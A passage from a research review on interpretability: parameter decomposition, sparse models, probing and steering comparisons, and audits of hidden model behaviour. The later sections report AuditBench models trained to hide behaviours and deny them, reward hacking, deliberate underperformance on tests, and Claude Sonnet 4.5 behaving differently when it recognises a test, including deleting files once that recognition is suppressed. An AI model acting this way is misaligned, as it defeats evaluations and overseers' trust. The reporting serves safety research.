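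Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed only the 28 million or so weights outside the tables that convert words to and from activations. This seems to be the largest language model decomposed in this way by late 2026. GPT-3, from 2020, was about 2,600 times larger. The team found roughly 10,000 active pieces, of which 205 on average mattered at any one position in a text.

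Many of these pieces had recognizable roles. Some spanned several attention heads, which addresses the difficulty attribution graphs had with attention. One combination detected the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". The team also edited by hand how the model handled emotion words and got the change they intended.

The decomposition matches the original model most closely when every piece stays on. The original model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 2.71. With every piece on, the loss was 2.72, equivalent to 82 percent of the original training computation. Partially removing unimportant pieces at random raised the loss to 2.84, or 27 percent of the computation. Keeping only pieces above various thresholds of importance gave losses between 2.94 and 3.02, or 8 to 12 percent. These results give more support to the claim that all the pieces together nearly reproduce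 the network than to the claim that about 205 of them account for its behavior at any one position.

The method did worse when combinations were chosen to do damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the gap between the predictions of the original and altered models, where zero means no difference. A 20-step search for a damaging combination produced a gap of 0.83. The gap rose to 3.8 at 80 steps and 25 at 160, where the altered model's predictions had little to do with the original's. The team argues that complete resistance to such attacks might not be desirable. Still, pieces that the method had labeled unimportant could together ruin the model's output, so the labels cannot be entirely right.

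These results compare reasonably well with those of other methods. The GPT-4 autoencoder also recovered 10 percent of the training computation, but for only one layer instead of a whole model. This comparison is rough, because the two models differ enormously in size and may have been trained with different efficiency. VPD also described the small model's MLPs more accurately than transcoders with a similar number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the same objectives, though they then overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on.

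### Training models to have few connections

All of these tools analyze existing networks. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it while every other component was frozen at its average activity over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit's components while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were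 necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 components and nine connections, and the team could describe all of them. An early layer contains a neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, so the model writes the matching mark.

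A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The researchers predicted that in a very long nested list the average would fall too low, and the model would write one bracket where two are needed. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets instead of one. Both predictions were correct, even for the full model with nothing removed. Long nested lists also caused the error in dense models of similar ability. Sharkey and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering would let researchers predict failures on unusual inputs, and here it did, though only for a very simple behavior.

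The new circuits are usually compared with the best-known circuit from 2022. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like Sutter and colleagues' example about Juana and Kristi. Their circuit for this task, called indirect object identification, contained 26 attention heads. Leo Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that each head has 64 channels and that the circuit did not try to explain the MLPs. He says the new circuits explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, which would be a reduction from more than 1,500 channels.

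But Gao's team trained new models to be easier to interpret rather than explaining existing ones, so their work leaves GPT-2 small as hard to decompose as it was in 2022. The 16-fold reduction is a fairer measure of what sparse training achieved because it compares models on the same tasks, but sparse training doesn't shrink the circuits in any existing dense model. Gao acknowledges this limitation but guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models.

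Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that a simple map can translate, but not yet that they compute with it in the same way.

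The computation required is a more basic limit. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than equally capable dense ones. Gao and colleagues could not scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they do not expect to train frontier models this way. They also spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted in detail, all chosen because they looked simple. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the team left out other components with 1,217 more. Finding such a circuit without already knowing the task would probably be difficult.

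### How much of a sparse model is understandable

A few clean circuits are weak evidence about the rest of a model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs of four models without first choosing a behavior to study. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program meant to identify where that weight matters.

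The researchers tested each program by removing the weight everywhere except where the program predicted it mattered, and then removing it only in those places. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it only in the predicted places brings the loss down to 2.02, the program has recovered 80 percent of the effect. Restoring it only in the other places should then recover little of the effect. A weight passed if the predicted places recovered at least 75 percent of the effect, the other places recovered at most 25 percent, and the predicted places made up no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes programs that predict the weight matters everywhere.

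| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test. But most nonzero weights failed it, even in models designed for interpretability. A weight that failed could still have a role, since a short program may not capture that role and one weight may do several things. The test also covers only when a weight matters, which is easier to explain than what the weight does.

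How interpretable a model appears can depend heavily on the test. In Pythia, 12 percent of the weights appeared interpretable on the text used to write the descriptions, but almost none did after stricter checks. Many earlier reports of understandable features relied on tests closer to the first, more lenient one.

Researchers are still working at small scale. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents sparse models as a controlled testbed for interpretability, uses a five-layer model with a width of 256, trained on short children's stories. Its scaling results suggest that larger models are possible, but nobody has yet shown that they would be as easy to interpret.

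### Self-repair

Some of the remaining difficulty seems to come from the networks themselves. Researchers usually test a component by disabling it and assuming that it was responsible for whatever the model then does worse. This inference is unreliable when other components compensate for the disabled one, an effect called self-repair. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads in GPT-2 that copied the right name, other heads that had previously done little did much of the copying instead.

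Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair across several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one artificial task. They found that it was common. When a component was removed, later components usually restored only part of its effect, though they sometimes overcorrected, and the amount restored varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The components therefore interact, and the measured importance of one depends on what the others do in its absence.

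Part of the effect arises because a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before producing its answer. If a researcher removes one contribution, the remaining ones can grow in proportion, even though no component is acting as a backup. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of an attention head's output. When the head is removed, these neurons cancel less, which again looks like repair.

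Researchers can identify the causes of self-repair, so it supports weak integration better than strong integration. The parts influence one another a great deal, but taking over when certain heads fail can still be described as a part's task. Self-repair does make a full decomposition longer, since it may have to describe what happens without each important part. Testing combinations of parts, as VPD does, only partly helps. If either of two parts can produce the output alone, VPD can label one important and the other unimportant and still pass its own test, so the decomposition would omit the backup.

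### Tiny models that remain unexplained

The size of language models could explain most of these failures. Size is much less of an obstacle in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

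ARC sets an unusually exact standard for understanding. An explanation must make it possible to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random testing with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, the total "surprise" left in the explanation must be no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip.

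The smallest network in the case study has ten weights and compares two numbers. ARC divided its possible inputs into six regions and worked out how it behaves in each. This analysis predicted an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC counted 14 bits of surprise for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, four for comparing coefficients in four regions, and 22 for noticing that two pairs of coefficients were almost exactly equal. The total of 40 bits is plausibly what training had to supply, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

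A network with 32 weights, which handles three numbers, is the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC can explain some of it very well. Two of its neurons, a and b, follow approximately these rules whenever a new number x arrives:

a<sub>new</sub> = a + b

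b<sub>new</sub> = ReLU(x − a − b)

If both start at zero and the numbers are 3, 5 and 4, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0). Their sum is always the largest number so far, and b is how much the latest number raised it. Other neurons use these two to calculate what the maximum would be without a particular earlier number. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time.

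But that didn't explain the trained network. Only five of its neurons have connections sparse enough for this kind of reading, and most of the other 11 are densely connected. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade version. The errors in its approximations also grew as it considered more complicated neurons, and it could not use what it knew to estimate accuracy well. ARC would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough.

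Outsiders have made some progress. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a reader's reply to the post, gives a formula that fits the inputs to four of the neurons almost perfectly, though its author calls this far from a complete explanation. Another reader in the same discussion found that disabling almost any neuron severely damages accuracy, and that the network seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest.

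This is the best evidence in the record for heavy integration in a trained network, but the same reader's later work suggests how it might be decomposed. Once someone knows which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear, and a few directions account for most of the output. The pattern of active neurons was fairly stable after a large number arrived in the input. That amounts to one rule per context, like the four rules for the two-neuron example in the discussion of coordinates. It is still unclear whether the list of contexts is short enough for the rules to count as understanding. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described these models as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

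ARC argues that because language models can easily do the same tasks, understanding the tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for understanding large ones. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A tiny network has to use every neuron for as much as possible, while a large one has room to keep its mechanisms separate, so the large one might be easier to decompose for its size. It might also do the task by a different and more readable method. Still, anyone who expects to fully decompose a frontier model should be able to explain why a network with 432 weights is so hard to decompose.

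### What the strictest tests show

How much progress the experiments show depends on how strict the test is. Gao proposes two kinds of test. One replaces the activity of the network's features with activity predicted from their written explanations, and checks whether the network still works. The other, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from different inputs wherever the explanation implies that the difference shouldn't matter. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as before.

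According to Gao, every existing technique still scored zero on the strongest tests of this kind in late 2025, so researchers use weaker ones. His team's sparse circuits, for example, passed the averaging test, which is easier than full causal scrubbing. The zero scores did not obviously change in 2026. VPD's search for damaging combinations is a demanding test of a similar kind, and the decomposition fails it when the search runs long enough.

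Explanations that score zero can still be partly true. The bracket circuit led to correct predictions of two surprising failures. When a test replaces many parts at once, small mistakes can build up until the network stops working, so even a fairly good explanation might score zero. Gao thinks the zeros leave plenty of room to measure progress, but they also mean that nobody can yet say how close the field is to full decomposition.

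### Which shortfalls have remained

| Outcome | Shortfall | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Neurons were the only available parts | Autoencoders and parameter decomposition find parts that cut across neurons |
| Removed | The sparsity penalty made features look too weak | Later autoencoders keep a fixed number of features and need no penalty |
| Reduced | Features split as the dictionary grows | VPD's pieces split less than transcoder features |
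| Reduced | Computations spread across attention heads had no clear parts | VPD separated several of them, in a four-layer model |
| Reduced | Circuits were too large to read | Circuits are about 16 times smaller, but only in models trained to be sparse |
| Persisted | Decompositions reproduce only part of a model's ability | Equivalent to 10 percent of training for one layer of GPT-4, and 8 to 27 percent for a whole small model |
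| Persisted | Rigorous methods work only on small models | The largest have tens of millions of weights |
| Persisted | Explanations fail the strictest tests | Zero scores for every technique in late 2025; the 432-weight network is still unexplained |

The obstacles researchers have removed came from the choice of parts or from a flaw in how the tools were trained, and both had made networks look more integrated than they were. This is a reason for caution about any new claim that a network has no parts. Nearly all the remaining obstacles concern completeness. With better tools, researchers can explain more behaviors, and explain them more exactly, but they have not shown that these explanations will eventually cover a whole model. As researchers have adopted stricter standards, they have had to work on smaller networks, from Claude 3 Sonnet for labeled features to a network with 67 million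 weights for VPD and one with 32 weights for ARC's idea of full understanding.

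## How probing, steering and behavioral tests compare with decomposition

A decomposition that leaves much of a network unexplained could still be the best tool for a particular job. Researchers have tested this by giving decomposition and simpler methods the same task. Nearly all of these comparisons used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so they are weak evidence about newer approaches such as parameter decomposition. Simpler methods usually did better when researchers knew in advance what they were looking for, but it is harder to judge which methods are better at finding something unknown.

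### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported an attempt to recognize harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. An ordinary linear probe gives each prompt a score based on the activations x of one layer:

score = w·x + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. An SAE probe does the same with SAE features, usually only a few, instead of raw activations. The team expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in its training data.

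They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (wording designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of these test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

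The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on new ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, where the team had expected them to do better. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

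Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations left out information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts than one trained on the original activations, but 0.048 lower on new prompts. The reconstruction error therefore included something that helps a probe recognize harmful intent in an unfamiliar setting.

The SAEs also helped the researchers clean the linear probe's training data. While inspecting the SAE features that best separated the two training sets, the researchers noticed one that seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. Without that step, the linear probe might have learned them too.

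### More than a hundred other probing tasks

Testing one concept in one model could give an unrepresentative result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

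The test simulates a practitioner who has five standard ways of training a probe and is deciding whether to add SAE probes as a sixth. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on a validation set, and only then measures it on test data. This prevents lucky results on the test data from making SAE probes look more useful than they are.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful overall advantage when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They also did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse on eight datasets with altered test prompts.

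A feature's description can be accurate for the text researchers examined and still mislead, because the feature may be narrower than the concept described. One feature, described as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 at recognizing the phrase "living room" in English sentences. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last position. When they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 percent to 19.6 percent. But it fell to 8.7 percent when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from the whole text, so most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

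The team also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs were perhaps slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, concludes that reconstruction loss, one of the field's usual measures of a decomposition, may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

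### A case where SAE probes won

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports a result in the other direction. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten on probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The probes had to work on real messages in English and Japanese, but for privacy reasons the companies could train them only on synthetic ones.

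The team ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes on either its activations or SAE features. The SAE probes lost much less accuracy than the activation probes when they moved from synthetic to real messages. They also beat attention probes, a stronger baseline that combines information from different positions in the text.

Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger, and the SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to the size of the layer, which might reduce feature splitting. The probes also classified each word or piece of a word instead of a whole prompt. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support, and on English text alone, SAE probes did not beat ordinary ones.

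SAE probes were not clearly the best method overall. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, found as many items as the SAE probe when the boundaries had to match exactly, and more when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire sells interpretability and ran this test itself on private data, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and the result is a good reason not to assume that linear probes always transfer better.

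Goodfire also tested a purely behavioral method, asking Llama 3.1 8B to identify the personal information and using its written answer. The F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed items and false alarms) was 51 percent, against 96 percent for the SAE probe on the same model. The activations contained information that a simple request did not bring out, but the gap is partly due to training, because the probe had learned from labeled examples. Much larger models could do the task about as well as the probe when asked, at 10 to 500 times the cost.

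### Steering toward a chosen concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of changing a model's behavior, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. One half tests whether each method can recognize passages that contain a concept. The other tests whether it can make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

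overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method gets no credit for making the model produce output about baseball if that output doesn't address the question.

| Method | Recognizing the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
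| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

The difference in means is one of the simplest steering methods. Researchers average the activations for passages with a concept, subtract the average for passages without it, and use the result as a direction. This method beat SAE features at both tasks. But every method that added a fixed direction performed far worse than prompting, and only ReFT-r1 came close to fine-tuning.

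The high recognition scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. Many of the test passages must therefore contain obvious vocabulary, and a probe could recognize them without detecting anything interesting about how the model works.

The SAE scores also partly reflect the quality of the features' labels, which other software had written. Using labeled examples to choose the feature raised recognition from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues thought better labels might help, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) suggests that they do. Jørgensen and Hansen labeled SAE features in Gemma 2 9B by comparing when they were active with the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each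 site. For several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. The gap between features and prompting mostly closed when the comparison considered only how well the answers included the concept.

This comparison is looser than a rerun of the benchmark because the LoRA scores came from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which they had found good features. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the new concepts were probably easier. Even so, the study is fairly good evidence that *AxBench* understated what SAE features can do. Their low score came at least partly from not knowing which feature to use.

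### How probes and steering go wrong

Probes can succeed for the wrong reason. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets contains passages labeled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. They noticed that the best SAE feature mainly detected punctuation, then found that the AI passages more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. When they ran the ordinary probe on a large sample of other text, it too was most active on punctuation. The probe had learned at least partly to detect periods, so a change in formatting could mislead anyone who relied on it to identify AI writing.

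Probes can also fail to transfer when the training data has no such obvious flaw. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes could detect whether a question is answerable. Probes on raw activations outperformed SAE features on the kind of data used for training. On four other datasets the results were mixed, and both methods' performance varied considerably. The harmful-intent probe's near-perfect performance is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe for another property will work in an unfamiliar setting.

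Steering has side effects. In *AxBench*, every method made the model worse at following instructions as researchers increased the steering strength. In the earlier layers, stronger steering first increased the presence of the concept, then reduced it. Jørgensen and Hansen, who are more optimistic about SAE features, still describe steering with them as "controlled damage" to the model.

The linear probe's results in *AxBench* are more puzzling. It recognized concepts almost perfectly but had one of the lowest steering scores. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two neurons, where s is the strength of a concept and n is something unrelated:

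x<sub>1</sub> = s + n

x<sub>2</sub> = n

The best way to read s is to calculate x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, so a good probe has the direction (1, −1). But the model represents the concept along (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the activations increases s by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Adding the probe's direction increases s by 2 but also reduces the unrelated quantity n by 1. A probe can use any activity that helps cancel noise, even if changing that activity would have unwanted effects. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar distinction for SAEs, in which the encoder detects a feature and the decoder's direction represents it.

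### Searching for a planted behavior

In all of these tests, someone had already chosen the property to detect or control, but safety researchers may have to look for a problem without knowing what it is. An auditing game imitates this situation. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and other people try to find out what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 in which three of four teams found a model's hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. The teams could combine several methods, so their success does not show how much decomposition contributed. The game was also easier than searching for a naturally occurring goal, because the organizers had trained the model partly on synthetic documents that described those flaws, and these documents were easy to spot in the training data. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such description.

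In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a repeatable benchmark. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behavior, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

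The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. The researchers ran the investigation 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which was behavioral, raised this to 58.0 percent. Another language model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, and the model under investigation completed them outside the usual chat format. Two similar behavioral tools, which made the model write the user's side of a conversation or continue from the opening words of an answer, reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

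Tools that read or changed the activations did less well. On the easiest group of models, five such tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. SAEs helped little on any group overall. Steering the models toward honesty reduced success across all models to 22.3 percent, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time investigating these false leads.

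SAEs did help in some cases. One group of models had a hidden habit of criticizing laws on AI. On a model in this group, the agent discovered the habit in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAE features, because features related to AI regulation led it to ask about the subject. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two behavioral tools, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that described activations in words.

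The behavioral tools might lose their advantage elsewhere. They worked best on models that had learned from documents, where text completion reached more than 80 percent. Such a model may reproduce its training material when given the beginning of a document. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game in which outside access alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

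The agent's skill also limited the results. One model had a habit of faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. SAE features pointed to programming competition formats, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the habit. A person or a more capable agent might have used the same clue better. *AuditBench* therefore measures a tool together with this agent's ability to use it. Behavioral tools may suit a language-model agent especially well because they produce ordinary text.

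### Finding things nobody was looking for

Decomposition should have its clearest advantage in discovery. Unlike a probe, an SAE learns without labels, so it might include a feature that nobody would have thought to look for, as with the question marks in the harmful-intent data.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes SAEs as useful for discovering unexpected things, but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for. Its examples of discoveries include features that represent whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing, and evidence that a model plans text before writing it.

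These findings are real, but most are single cases with no competing method. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to make that comparison for flaws in datasets. An SAE feature led them to suspect that CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, contained many wrong labels. The majority vote of three large language models disagreed with about 25 percent of the labels in a sample. An ordinary probe also disagreed with many of the suspicious labels, but the SAE feature was considerably better at classifying the examples whose labels appeared wrong.

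Researchers first noticed the flaws in CoLA and the AI-writing dataset through SAE features, then found that an ordinary probe could have revealed them too. Knowing what to look for makes a second search much easier, so this does not show that they would have found the flaws as quickly without SAEs. *AuditBench* is fairer in this respect because the agent starts every run without knowing the answer, and SAEs did poorly there. It is plausible that decomposition is better for discovery, but controlled tests have not yet established this for language models in general.

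### What working probes and steering directions show about integration

A linear probe is simpler than full decomposition, but it still depends on a kind of separability, even in a network that researchers can't take apart. The harmful-intent probe used one fixed set of weights for every prompt, including prompts with jailbreaks that weren't in its training data. This works only if one direction in the activations tracks harmful intent in much the same way whatever else the prompt contains.

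In a strongly integrated network, a direction that tracked harmful intent in one prompt might track something unrelated in the next, so a fixed linear probe would fail on new prompts. A probe that works on new prompts is therefore evidence against strong integration, at least for the property it detects. Anyone who abandons decomposition for linear probes because they think networks are strongly integrated needs to explain why the probes work.

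Being able to read a property from a model doesn't show that any part of the model is there to compute it. A thermometer can read the temperature of a gas even though no particular group of molecules is responsible for it. Some properties are also easy to read from the words in the prompt. This is less likely to explain the result for harmful intent than for the concepts in *AxBench*, because the harmful-intent test included harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words and harmful prompts in disguise.

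Successful steering is stronger evidence because researchers intervene on the model. If adding the same direction makes a model mention baseball in answers to many unrelated questions, and the answers remain fluent and relevant, researchers can control that tendency fairly independently of the others. Steering also has side effects, so the independence is only partial, which fits weak integration well. Prompting and fine-tuning don't support the same inference because they can change activity throughout the model at once.

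Neither probing nor steering comes close to showing that full decomposition is possible. Researchers could read and control a few hundred properties of a network while a large part of it still had no useful division into parts. A probe that fails on new data doesn't show that the network is strongly integrated either, because the network may represent the property nonlinearly, or the probe may have learned a shortcut from its training examples.

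### Why losing to a baseline is weak evidence

An SAE probe could do worse than a linear probe even if the network had separate features and the autoencoder had found all of them. Suppose that what people call harmful intent depends equally on 100 features. A linear probe can add all 100 directions into one, while an SAE probe limited to 20 features has to leave out the other 80. The linear probe does better because the task requires summarizing many features, not identifying each one.

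Smith and colleagues consider this possibility when explaining the result. They also suggest that the autoencoder may have missed important directions, or represented misleading patterns as clearly as the real signal. They suspect a mixture of these explanations and find it hard to draw a clear conclusion. Only some of the explanations would be a problem for SAEs as a method, and none requires the network to be strongly integrated.

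Steering scores also depend on the whole procedure, not just on the network. On Gemma 2 9B, SAE features went from far below LoRA in 2025 to roughly level with it in 2026, when researchers chose and labeled them differently. The network had not become less integrated in that time, so the earlier score partly reflected the labels and the choice of concepts.

Repeated losses still help researchers choose a tool. If SAEs had captured most of the concepts that matter in a model, they would be unlikely to lose so often on so many kinds of task. That is evidence about SAEs, and to learn how much a loss also reveals about the network, researchers could repeat the comparisons on small models whose true features they already know. Kantamneni and colleagues propose doing this with models trained on board games, and suspect that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. If the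 true features lost to a linear probe there, losing would clearly not be a sign that a network can't be decomposed.

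## What audits of frontier models show about safety payoffs

Developers of frontier models face a harder problem than the investigators in an auditing game, because they have to decide whether to release a model without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. Since 2025 Anthropic has examined the activations of its new models as part of this decision, while researchers at Google DeepMind have explained some of Gemini's misbehavior just by reading its reasoning. None of these investigations came close to a full decomposition. They are also not controlled comparisons, because the developers chose which methods to try and what to publish. But they cover the most capable models, and mostly behavior that nobody planted.

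### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score

In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios in which it worked on its own and had a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but more than 80 percent of the time its output included a remark that it seemed to be in a test.

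Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* notes that it isn't enough to discard every run in which the model mentions a test if the model can recognize one without saying so. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for signs of recognition in the model's activations. They believe this was the first such audit of a frontier language model before its release.

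The researchers first trained an SAE on a middle layer and used it to compare the finished model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the invented scenarios, the feature whose activity grew most between the two was one for fake or suspicious content. They measured its activity on the scenario text alone, before the model had written anything, so the increase could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested. Features for fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also became more active on one or more of the tests.

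A second method needed only the scores that a model gives to each possible next word. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

For example, if the score for a word had risen from 1 to 2, setting α to 1 would raise it to 3. The amplified model's output mentioned tests more often and earlier, and in one scenario it mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5's output had not.

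Neither method could show that recognizing tests changed how the model behaved, so the researchers used steering. They chose 14 directions that might represent recognition, ten of them SAE features and four derived from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they subtracted the activations for a sentence introducing a real scenario from those for a sentence introducing a fictional one. They then repeated the tests while steering the model away from each direction.

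Every direction they tried on the 100 scenarios made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave.

| Test | Mentioned a test | Misbehaved without steering | Misbehaved with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

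In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had been sharing a company's private techniques with students, and a compliance scan was about to expose it. During a maintenance window, it could delete the files without leaving a record. It refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognizing the test had influenced its refusal, even though it never said so. However, the steered model also skipped the reasoning that normally comes before such a deletion, so the steering may just have made it reason less well.

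### Whether the true rate was 8 percent

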